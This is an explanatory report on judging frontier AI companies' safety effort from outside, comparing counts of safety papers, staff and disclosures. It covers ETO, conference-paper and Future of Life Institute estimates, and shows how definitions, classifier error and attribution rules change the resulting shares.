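# Judging AI companies' safety effort from outside: publications, job advertisements and staff profiles

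## What are outsiders trying to measure, and why do they need proxies?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also pay people to make it safe. These staff test new models for dangerous abilities, study why models misbehave and build filters against misuse. Many people outside the companies want to know how much of this work each company does, and how it compares with its work on making AI more capable. The companies rarely disclose these figures, so outsiders instead count safety research papers, advertisements for safety jobs, and staff whose professional profiles or team pages show that they work on safety.

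In this report, safety effort means the people, money and compute that a company puts into making its AI systems safe. Compute is processing time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A proxy is a public, countable quantity that stands in for one that outsiders cannot observe. For example, the number of safety papers a company published last year can serve as a proxy for the hours its researchers spent on safety.

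### Which companies, and who wants to know

A frontier company, or frontier lab, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The British government's 2023 definition of frontier AI, quoted in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The group changes as the most advanced models change, so somebody has to decide who is in it. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report in which independent experts grade companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute considered rankings on Arena (a public leaderboard of AI models), evidence of continued investment in frontier systems, and a wish to include North America, Europe and Asia. It chose nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. DeepSeek had no model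 in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it in because of its sustained investment. An average across "the frontier companies" therefore depends a little on who chose them.

Safety work uses inputs (people, money and compute) to produce outputs (papers, software tools and test results), some of which reach the public. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company's risk managers must have human, financial and computational resources, along with access to information, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

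Journalists use these quantities to check what companies say about themselves. Olson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated staffing and concluded that investment in safety roles looked "like a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. Philanthropic funders want to know which research the companies already pay for, since a grant probably does more where nobody else is spending. A researcher with a job offer wants to know whether the safety team is growing. Others want to check whether a company kept a promise, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to controlling AI smarter than humans.

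Regulators are better placed than other outsiders. On 2 August 2026, under the timetable in the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission gained the power to request information and access to models. It therefore needs proxies less, though what a company tells a regulator does not automatically reach anyone else.

### What companies disclose

The simplest way to learn the size of a safety team is to ask. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute sent the nine companies a survey. It asked them to name their technical safety teams and give the approximate number of full-time equivalent (FTE) technical staff in each, with two half-time researchers counting as one FTE. The institute made clear what to count by giving examples of relevant work and asking respondents to count each person once, by primary team. Five companies returned the survey. Z.ai gave a number, "10+".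 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of research but gave no numbers.

The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. xAI did not return the survey, and the index records no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. A reader may suspect that xAI has no such team, but the missing survey doesn't show whether it lacks one or just hasn't disclosed it.

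Spending is no easier to measure. The research organisation Epoch AI splits the spending of three AI companies into compute for research and development (R&D), other compute, staff and the rest. For Anthropic, it had to rely on press reports. Projected 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion imply expenses of about $9.7 billion, but Epoch AI could not separate staff costs from that total. If outsiders cannot determine total staff costs, they are unlikely to be able to determine how much of them goes to safety.

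Totals sometimes become public. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, and the same collection includes databases of companies' staff and funding and a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings. Companies also occasionally volunteer figures on how they use their resources, as Anthropic has for compute, but they don't do so regularly, and they have recently become less open in general. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI developers disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025. Compute was among the major gaps in disclosure.

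Outsiders also have little data on how much harm a company's systems do, so they cannot easily judge results instead of effort. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, finds that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

### Three tests of a proxy

A count of papers, job advertisements or staff profiles can be precise and still useless. The same three questions help to separate better counts from worse ones in each case.

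A good proxy tracks the quantity it stands in for. If a company doubles its safety effort, the proxy should rise, and if the effort stays flat, the proxy should stay roughly flat too. A proxy that once tracked its target can also stop doing so. Policymakers have used training compute as a proxy for a model's capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that this proxy has become less reliable, partly because some uses of compute add more to capability than others, and partly because developers now also improve models after training, for instance by giving them web search. This problem remains even if the compute figure is accurate. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, takes a similar view of a count of company publications, calling it an accurate measurement of a variable whose link to the quantity of interest is dubious.

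A proxy should be repeatable, meaning that two people who apply the same rule to the same material should get nearly the same number. In practice they may search different places. A reader of Finke's analysis pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the count had apparently missed. Someone who included that blog would get a different total for the same company and years. Repeatability also isn't enough on its own. Everyone who counts the word "safety" on a company's careers page would get the same number, but it would be a poor measure of the company's safety effort.

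A company can change how it scores on a proxy without changing its safety effort. It could rename a team, split one paper into three short posts, or leave an old job advertisement online. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a measure tends to lose its value once people start aiming at it. Even detailed internal records have this problem. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their compute, but warn that a company could misclassify its work without explicit deception. A manager who has to classify an ambiguous project will tend to pick the category that looks better. A proxy can also make effort look lower than it is. If a company stops publishing for commercial reasons, its paper count will fall even though its researchers carry on as before.

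### Level and share, input and output

Suppose a company has 40 safety staff among 400 employees. Two years later it has 80 safety staff among 1,600. The level of safety staffing, which is the plain number, has doubled. The safety share, which is safety staff divided by all staff, has halved:

| | Safety staff | All staff | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 400 | 10% |
| Two years later | 80 | 1,600 | 5% |

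A press release about the safety team doubling and a critical article about its share of staff halving would both be correct, because the share falls whenever total staff grows faster than the safety team.

The level of safety staffing is the better guide for tasks that need roughly the same number of people whatever the size of the company. Checking whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon may be one such task. If the need for safety work instead grows with the pace at which the rest of the company makes models more able, the share is the better guide. In the example, each safety employee had nine colleagues doing other work at the start and nineteen at the end.

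Readers also can't interpret a share without knowing which employees the total includes. If 600 of the 1,600 employees work in sales, support and administration, the 80 safety staff are 5% of the whole company and 8% of the remaining 1,000. The choice of total matters more for Google DeepMind because it is part of a much larger company. Its safety staff would be a far larger share of DeepMind's employees than of Google's.

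Staff are an input to safety work and papers are an output, so more staff does not necessarily mean more papers. A team of 80 might publish less than a team of 40 did because its projects take longer, it spends its time testing products, or the company has become more secretive. Of the three counts, profiles and team pages come closest to measuring the staff a company already has, since advertisements show only the staff it says it wants and papers show only the output it chose to release.

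### What counts as safety work

People use "safety" for at least seven kinds of work at AI companies:

- Alignment: getting a model to do what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking.
- Interpretability: working out from a model's internal computations how it arrives at its answers.
- Dangerous-capability tests: finding out whether a model could, for example, help an attacker break into computer systems.
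- Misuse safeguards: training models to refuse harmful requests, and building filters and monitors to catch the requests that get through.
- Security: protecting the company's systems from intruders, and its models from theft.
- Trust and safety: enforcing the rules of use and handling abuse of products, for instance by closing the accounts of fraudsters.
- Fairness: measuring and reducing differences in how a model treats different groups of people.

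How far down this list somebody counts can matter more than how carefully they count. In its survey question, the Future of Life Institute separated immediate product safety, such as preventing users from persuading a model to break its rules, from forward-looking research such as interpretability. The only number in the replies was Z.ai's "10+" staff, who belong to a team that the company describes entirely in terms of product safety. Somebody counting only forward-looking research would have to exclude them all, leaving no number from the replies. Security is hard to measure for a different reason. Companies rarely disclose what they invest in protecting their models from theft, so the institute could not assess it.

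In a sample account invented by Dean and Larsen, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D, 4% for R&D with minimal effect on capabilities, and 4% for monitoring misuse. The rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the R&D with minimal effect on capabilities were safety research, counting the monitoring as safety too would double the company's safety share of compute from 4% to 8%.

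### The disputed line between safety and capabilities

Capabilities research is research meant to make AI systems more able. Some work makes them both more able and safer, and the standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people look at two answers from a model and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the original model over many rounds so that the second model scores its answers higher.

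Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) steers a model towards what people want, and developers use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, so it can be called safety work. But it also turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, which is a large part of what customers pay for. The Future of Life Institute lists RLHF under immediate product safety. Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also benefits safety, and most RLHF would count as capabilities under that rule. A company with 30 people on human feedback and 20 on interpretability would have 50 safety staff if human feedback counts as safety work, and 20 if it doesn't.

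In a November 2026 proposal, *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. They need a rule for what falls under the limit, and they set three requirements for it. Restricting the listed activities should slow progress substantially, the rule should still work when companies reframe their activities to escape it, and reasonable experts should largely agree on how it applies to a given case. These requirements closely resemble the three tests above, although Westover and Sheffield are designing a limit and not a measurement.

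They observe that one very simple rule, calling everything an AI company does a capabilities activity, meets all three requirements. They prefer a narrower rule, partly so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety. They think the boundaries are too fuzzy for any rule to identify exactly the work that improves capabilities, so they would rather label harmless work "capabilities" than miss work that speeds up AI progress. If even the narrower rule proves too hard to apply, they would consider dropping its exemption for narrow safety activities, and safety research would then count towards the limit.

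That bias makes sense for a limit, but a measure of safety effort based on the same rule would probably be too low, because all doubtful cases count as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This does not carry over to counts of people, because a theorist who works with pen and paper is one FTE like anyone else.

The alternative is to let each company draw its own line. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a company pausing capabilities research by itself could define the pause in terms of its existing teams, which would disrupt its other work less than a general definition would. The company could then bring its definition closer to other companies' over time. This is sensible for a company that wants to act quickly, but it makes companies harder to compare from outside, because one may put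 its human-feedback staff in a safety team while another puts the same kind of staff in a product team. A count based on team names will then show a difference in safety effort when the companies may differ only in how they organise their staff.

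## What share of AI research is about safety, and how is a paper classed as safety work?

Recent estimates of the safety share of AI research range from about 2% to about 8%. There is no official list of safety papers, so anyone making an estimate must first choose a set of papers, such as everything published in English or everything accepted at a few conferences. They then use a classifier, which can be a rule, a keyword list or an AI model, to separate safety papers from the rest. To compare organisations, they also need an attribution rule for assigning each paper to an organisation. Choices at any of these steps can double or halve the result.

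### Counting across all AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, searches its own database, the Merged Academic Corpus. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the database holds records of more than 280 million scholarly articles, including journal articles, conference papers and preprints, which researchers post online, often before peer review.

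ETO wrote its own definition of AI safety research because it found no accepted one. The research must help AI systems do what their makers intend, "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". A system that works in the laboratory may fail elsewhere because the data look different or because somebody feeds it malicious inputs, and work on either problem counts. The definition is broad on purpose, but it has limits:

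| Usually counts | Usually doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Robustness to unusual or malicious inputs | General gains in accuracy or efficiency |
| Explaining how AI systems reach decisions | Most work on protecting privacy in machine learning |
| Unwanted bias in AI systems | Philosophical arguments about what fairness is |
| Alignment with human values and intentions | Research agendas, and studies of safety research itself |
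| Monitoring, control and testing in deployment | AI that tackles safety problems in other fields, such as crime |

The definition would probably cover an article on how to make an AI system follow utilitarian values, but not one arguing that utilitarianism is the best ethical theory for AI developers to adopt. It would also cover a study of why a program for reading X-rays fails at a new hospital, though such a study has little to do with the work of a frontier company's alignment team.

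ETO's staff can't read millions of articles, so ETO trained a model to classify them as staff would. One set of models picks out the articles about AI. To build the safety classifier, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of these, and their labels matched the staff's 75% of the time. The team then wrote 83 rough rules, most of which look for particular words, venues or dates. It combined their results into provisional labels for the 2,806 articles and 15,000 others, and trained a simple statistical model on most of these articles.

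The team tested the model on articles it had held back. The model found 79.8% of those that staff had marked as safety research (its recall). Of the articles the model flagged, staff had marked 73.1% as safety research (its precision).

In April 2024, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles for 2017–2022, or 2% of all AI research. The annual number grew by 315% over the period. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported that 5% of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors in 2017–2021 were about safety, compared with 1% of Chinese papers. The data include only articles with an English title or abstract, so the Chinese figure covers only part of China's research.

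ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which added a year of data, counted about 45,000 safety articles for 2018–2023. That was still about 2% of AI research, because the field as a whole was also growing quickly.

ETO's public dashboard, the Research Almanac, now covers 2019–2024. Its safety tables don't give safety's share of AI research, but ETO's other figures allow a rough estimate. The 11,829 safety articles with an American author make up 21% of all safety articles in the tables, so the total is about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Safety's share is then roughly 2.5% to 3%.

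ETO rebuilt its data between this figure and the earlier 2%, so the apparent increase may not be real. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new method for identifying authors' organisations and the removal of one large commercial source, which reduced the corpus by about 7%. In the previous edition, 30% of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500, had American authors. In the new edition the number fell to 11,829, although it should have risen because the edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, a busier year. ETO warned that some counts would fall because it had corrected affiliations, and anyone comparing editions could easily mistake such a correction for a decline in research.

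The Almanac's ten most prolific organisations for 2019–2024 are mostly universities:

| Organisation | Safety articles | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 90.3 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 56.5 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 50.9 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 73.5 |
| Stanford University | 445 | 71.1 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 |
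| Google | 363 | 199.5 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | 358 | 53.0 |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 | 27.5 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 |

Among companies, IBM (241), Amazon (194), Tencent (162), Alibaba (125) and Meta (124) follow Google and Microsoft. Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts, has 93. Baidu is tenth with 76, and OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten. Bosch probably ranks this high because the definition of safety work is broad. A paper on whether a car's cameras still recognise pedestrians in fog counts as much as one on whether a language model deceives its users.

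A count of articles also doesn't measure their influence. About a third of Google's safety articles (119 of 363) are among the most-cited 10% for their year, compared with about a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's (126 of 646).

### Counting at the leading conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their most prominent work at conferences, which accept roughly a quarter of submissions. Three of the leading conferences are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, covers all 55,794 papers accepted by these three conferences from 2019 onwards.

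An AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of each paper and assigned it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class covers advanced AI and misalignment, meaning systems that pursue something other than what their developers intend. It is therefore much narrower than ETO's definition, which spans most of the first three classes. The model found 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of the total:

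| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold while the total number of papers at the conferences grew about fourfold, so the safety share grew 25-fold. The biggest jump came in 2024, when the share nearly tripled. Because of this growth, the 4.2% average understates the current share by a factor of two. The last row excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not taken place when the post appeared, but this probably doesn't distort the row much because the three conferences have had similar safety shares.

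Four lines of work make up 73% of these papers: interpretability (657), training methods for alignment (457), robustness against adversarial inputs (298), and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). Only 55 papers cover tests for dangerous capabilities, and only nine cover control, which means preventing an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to. Frontier companies do a good deal of testing for dangerous capabilities, so a share of conference papers is a poor guide to that part of their safety effort.

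Counting only papers accepted at these conferences also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears. The post therefore presents its results as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, not as a survey of the safety field. The boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy. The classification also does not establish whether a paper bears on catastrophic risk. The team considered adding a score for that, but found that AI models judged it poorly and people tended to disagree about it.

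A second analysis of conference papers comes to similar annual figures. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, wanted to know whether safety research addresses harm to Black people, and sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Besides the three conferences above, they include venues for language processing and for AI ethics. The two analyses agree closely on the safety share:

| Year | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Silva |
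|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The agreement between the two analyses is only weak evidence that their figures are right, because their data and methods are so similar. They share three conferences, which supply 59% of Silva's papers. Both use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and both define safety in terms of advanced AI and misalignment. If DeepSeek's models tend to misread a certain kind of paper, both sets of figures probably contain the same mistake.

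The share of papers that Silva's procedure classes as safety work depends heavily on how central safety must be to a paper. The first stage sorts papers by main focus and, when in doubt, keeps them as safety or ethics papers. It classed 3,172 papers as safety research, or 4.6% of the total. In the second stage, a longer prompt asks the model to rate whether safety is a side note in each paper, a goal equal to others, or the main goal. Removing the papers that treat safety as a side note left 2,182, or 3.1% of the total, which cut the share by about a third with the same definition of safety and the same body of papers.

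The mix of topics also changed. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% of Silva's safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, constraining and testing models rose from 18% to 60%. The number of interpretability papers still grew, but safety's share of AI research can rise even as a particular kind of safety research declines relative to the rest.

### Why the figures disagree

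Another conference study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), used a broader definition and a different method. Roytburg and Miller were studying how rarely safety and ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard matches that didn't belong. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords and 609 matched keywords of both kinds. Safety's share of all the papers searched is therefore 2.8% without the mixed papers and 3.4% with them.

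| Source | Papers searched | Years | Definition | Classifier | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, first estimate | English-language AI research | 2017–2022 | Broad | Model trained on staff judgements | 2% |
| ETO, latest data | English-language AI research | 2019–2024 | Broad | The same | 2.5–3% (derived) |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 3 conferences | 2019–2026 | Narrow | AI model | 4.2% |
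| Silva | 10 conferences | 2020–2025 | Narrow | AI model, two stages | 3.1% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences | 2020–2025 | Broad | Keywords, then AI model | 2.8–3.4% |

ETO has the lowest shares in the table even though it defines safety most broadly, while the three-conference dataset has a narrow definition and the highest shares. This seems surprising, because a broader definition should include more papers.

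The three-conference dataset gives a higher overall share of safety papers than ETO's data, mostly because it covers later years. It runs to 2026, and three-quarters of its safety papers date from 2025 and 2026. For 2019–2024, the period of ETO's latest data, 585 of its 31,566 papers are classed as safety work, or 1.9%. This is below the 2.5–3% derived from ETO's figures, as expected given the conference dataset's narrower definition. For 2019–2022, the conference share is 0.7%, compared with ETO's 2% for roughly the same years.

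The share also depends on which papers are counted as AI research. ETO's AI articles include nearly 200,000 on medicine, along with work in biology, robotics and other fields. Many of these apply an existing AI method to a practical problem and raise no safety question in either sense, so they lower the share. ETO counts almost a hundred times as many safety papers for 2019–2024 as the three-conference dataset does, but the two shares are fairly close only because ETO's total is also more than sixty times as large.

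The effect of the definition is clearest where two studies classified the same papers. Silva matched 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers with papers in the ten-conference collection. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva's first stage classed 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and explanation, 32% as general machine learning, and 10% as ethics. The main reason for the disagreement is that Roytburg and Miller's definition includes robustness and uncertainty in any AI system, whereas Silva's includes them only for highly capable ones. Papers that used safety vocabulary in a different sense account for some of the rest. The two studies agreed much more on ethics papers, putting 81% of them in the same class.

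Yet the two studies' overall safety shares, 2.8% and 3.1%, are almost the same. Studies can agree on how much safety research there is while disagreeing about which papers count. This may not matter when measuring the whole field, but it could matter a lot when judging a single company. A company that mostly publishes on the robustness of image recognition would score well in one study and badly in the other.

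The choice of what counts as safety work can also reflect a judgement about whose harms matter. Silva lists papers showing that toxic-language filters and some alignment training methods work badly for speakers of African American English. The classifier put these papers under ethics, although safety measures cause the harm. Under ETO's definition, unwanted bias in an AI system is a safety problem, so papers like these would normally count.

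Keyword searches and AI models misclassify papers in different ways. "Alignment" can mean making an AI system follow human intentions or lining up two medical images, and "bias" can be a social problem or a statistical quantity. A keyword search can't distinguish these meanings, which is why Roytburg and Miller added a language model and Silva used one from the start. A language model handles context better, but it applies whatever definition its prompt contains, and a title and abstract may not show what a paper is mainly about. ETO's classifier sometimes has even less text to work with, because ETO has an English abstract for only 41% of the articles in its corpus.

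### How classifier errors change a share

Even a classifier that is right most of the time can give a badly wrong share, because safety papers are rare. Suppose that 3% of 10,000 papers are truly about safety. The classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

| | Safety papers | Other papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |
| Number flagged | 270 | 194 | 464 |

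The classifier reports a safety share of 4.6%, about one and a half times the true figure. It missed 30 safety papers, but it added 194 that don't belong, because 2% of a very large group is more than 10% of a small one. The general formula is:

reported share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Here the recall is 0.90 and the false-positive rate, the fraction of other papers wrongly flagged, is 0.02. Subtracting the false-positive rate from the reported share, then dividing by the recall minus the false-positive rate, gives the true share: (0.0464 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.03.

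When a category is rare, false positives distort its measured share far more than missed papers do. The classifier in the example reports 4.6% when the true share is 3%. Catching every safety paper would raise the reported share to 4.9%, further from the truth, while halving the false-positive rate to 1% would lower it to 3.7%. False positives also make changes in the share look proportionally smaller. If the true share doubled from 3% to 6%, the reported share would rise by only 57%, from 4.6% to 7.3%.

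A classifier can look better in a test than it will be in use if the test has a larger share of safety papers. Suppose somebody tests the same classifier on 1,000 papers, half of them about safety. It catches 450 of the 500 safety papers and wrongly flags 10 of the others, so 98% of the papers it flags are about safety. Among the 10,000 papers above, only 58% of the flagged papers are about safety (270 of 464).

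ETO's precision of 73.1% may be too high for the whole corpus, because some of its test articles came from conferences and workshops with a connection to safety, where safety papers are presumably more common than in AI research generally. If the precision and the recall of 79.8% are both accurate, false positives and missed papers nearly cancel, and a reported share of 2% would correspond to a true share of 2% × 0.731 / 0.798, or about 1.8%. If precision is lower across the whole corpus, the true share is lower too. The 75% agreement between human readers also limits how accurate a classifier can be, since it can't match both readers when they disagree.

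The three-conference dataset doesn't include error rates for its classifier, but false positives were rare in 2019. The classifier flagged only 9 of that year's 2,701 papers, so even if it was wrong about all nine, its false-positive rate was about 0.3%. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 papers it flagged in 2026 would be false positives. The rate may have risen since 2019, because more researchers now mention safety or alignment in papers about something else, but only a very large increase could explain the whole trend.

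Silva checked the labels in more detail by having a second AI model, from a different family, repeat the classification on a sample. With the sample weighted to represent the whole collection, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research in 98% of cases. One of the researchers then judged the 30 papers on which the models disagreed. The researcher agreed with the original model on only 12 and would have dropped the other 18, all of which the original model had kept. This fits the instruction to keep doubtful papers and means the first-stage share of 4.6% is probably too high.

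Agreement was weaker on how central safety or ethics was to a paper. The two models agreed 85% of the time, but most papers pass this stage, so two careless judges who passed nearly everything would also agree often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researcher sided with the original model in 29 of 34 disputed cases. This kind of check misses papers that both models misjudged in the same way.

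None of these counts is easy to repeat exactly. The three-conference dataset is published with its code, prompts and results, including the model's reason for each decision. ETO can't release its corpus because it contains licensed data, though ETO's *Documentation* for another product describes applying the same safety classifier to OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Silva ran the AI models at a setting that makes their answers partly random, so a second run with the same prompt might sort some borderline papers differently.

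Classifier errors also distort comparisons between a company and the field. Suppose that 30% of a company's papers are about safety, compared with 3% of the field's. The classifier in the example would label 28% of the company's papers and 4.6% of the field's as safety work. It understates the company's share because it misses more safety papers than it wrongly includes, and overstates the field's because the opposite is true there. The company's share would appear to be about six times the field's instead of ten times.

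### Deciding whose paper it is

Most AI papers have several authors, often from different organisations. A frontier company's researcher may have led the work, contributed one experiment or only advised a student. Counting a company's papers therefore requires a rule for how much of each paper to attribute to the company.

According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac, an organisation gets full credit for every article with at least one author from that organisation. An article by two researchers at the University of Texas and one at the University of Tokyo counts once for each university, so adding up the organisations' totals counts some articles more than once. Credit goes to the employer named on the article, so when researchers move, their earlier work still counts for their old employer.

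In the three-conference dataset, an organisation's total depends heavily on the rule for crediting papers. The dataset's makers searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for the names of safety organisations and funders, and had an AI model check every match. They then counted both the papers each organisation led and those with at least one of its researchers. Google DeepMind led 42 safety papers and had at least one researcher on 107.

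The ranking of organisations also depends on whether papers are counted by who led them or by any author. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* ranks MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, first by papers led (48), followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal (46), and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind (107), OpenAI (74) and Anthropic (51) are well ahead when papers with any author from the organisation are counted. Company researchers often co-author or supervise work led by people elsewhere. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, so all these numbers are probably too low.

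The list of papers led also favours organisations that aren't companies. Fellowship programmes get credit even if a paper mentions them only in the acknowledgements, and the AI model sometimes named Mila as the leader when its members had only co-authored or mentored the work. Companies didn't get credit in these ways. MATS and Mila are ahead of Google DeepMind by only six and four papers, which is too little to conclude that either leads more safety research.

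A third method, fractional counting, gives each paper a value of one and divides it among the authors. If two of a paper's five authors work for a company, the company gets 0.4. The following example applies three rules to a company with authors on three papers:

| Paper | Authors | From the company | Any author | First author | Fraction of authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4, including the first | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
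| B | 10 | 1, not the first | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 5 | 2, including the first | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

Splitting credit for each paper equally among its authors makes the totals add up to the true number of papers, and gives a company little credit for a token co-author. But it assumes that all authors did equal work, which is rarely true. The first author of a machine-learning paper has usually done the most, and the last is often the senior researcher who supervised it. The method also needs a rule for authors with two employers.

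The method of counting co-authored papers can change a company's safety share as well as its total. Suppose a company's researchers appear on 20 safety papers and 80 others. They write the safety papers with university researchers and make up half the authors of each. No one else co-writes the other papers, because the company keeps its capabilities research in-house. If every paper with at least one company author counts as one, the safety share is 20 out of 100, or 20%. If each paper counts by the fraction of its authors who work at the company, the share is 10 out of 90, or about 11%. The first figure measures how often the company takes part in safety research. The second is closer to how much of the published work its own staff did, so it is usually the better measure of safety effort.

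Separate names within a company can also distort its count. ETO's corpus doesn't merge parts of an organisation with their parent, so it can list papers from Google Research and Google Cloud separately, and Google's 363 safety articles may leave out some from Google DeepMind. Google was among the three biggest producers of safety articles in ETO's previous edition and is seventh in the latest. Much of this drop may come from the new affiliation data, so the drop is weak evidence that Google has lost interest in safety.

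### From the field to a single company

A field-wide share is useful as a benchmark. In 2025, 6.1% of papers at the three conferences were about safety. If the same classifier labelled 12 of a company's 100 papers there as safety papers, the company's safety share would be about twice the average. The comparison is fair only if both shares use the same conferences, year, definition and classifier. Comparing the company's 12% with ETO's 2% would make the company look six times as committed to safety as the field, mostly because the two figures measure different things.

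Small numbers of safety papers limit even a fair comparison. A company with 50 papers at the 2025 conferences would have had about three on safety if it matched the average. A company with five safety papers out of 50 might be more committed to safety, or might just have been lucky in which of its papers reviewers accepted that year.

A company's share of the field's safety papers doesn't show how much of the company's own research is about safety. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 4.6%, but this partly reflects how much it publishes on everything. Those 107 papers would be about 11% of its output at these conferences if it had 1,000 papers there in total, but less than 4% if it had 3,000. The dataset doesn't include that total, because its makers looked up organisations only for the safety papers. The Almanac's company table also lists each company's safety articles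 without its total number of articles.

The rise in the field's share also does not imply that frontier companies have raised theirs. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in the three-conference dataset were linked to a safety organisation or funder on the dataset's list. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text were. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers outside these organisations, many of whom presumably work at universities. The field's safety share could keep rising even if every frontier company stopped publishing on safety, and companies also do research that they never publish.

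## How much safety research do the frontier companies publish?

No frontier company publishes more than about 20 papers a year on preventing large-scale harm from advanced AI, by the Future of Life Institute's count. For its 2026 index, the institute counted papers published from January 2023 to May 2026 and found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, and none from four of the nine companies. Counts that define safety more broadly give much larger numbers and rank the companies differently, as do counts that look for papers in different places.

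### Research on extreme risks

The institute counts work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment. This includes interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check). It also includes work on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the problem. Tools and data count too, though companies almost always publish these with a paper. The count excludes capabilities research, papers on hallucinations (falsehoods that a model makes up), and the model cards that companies release with new models.

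| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

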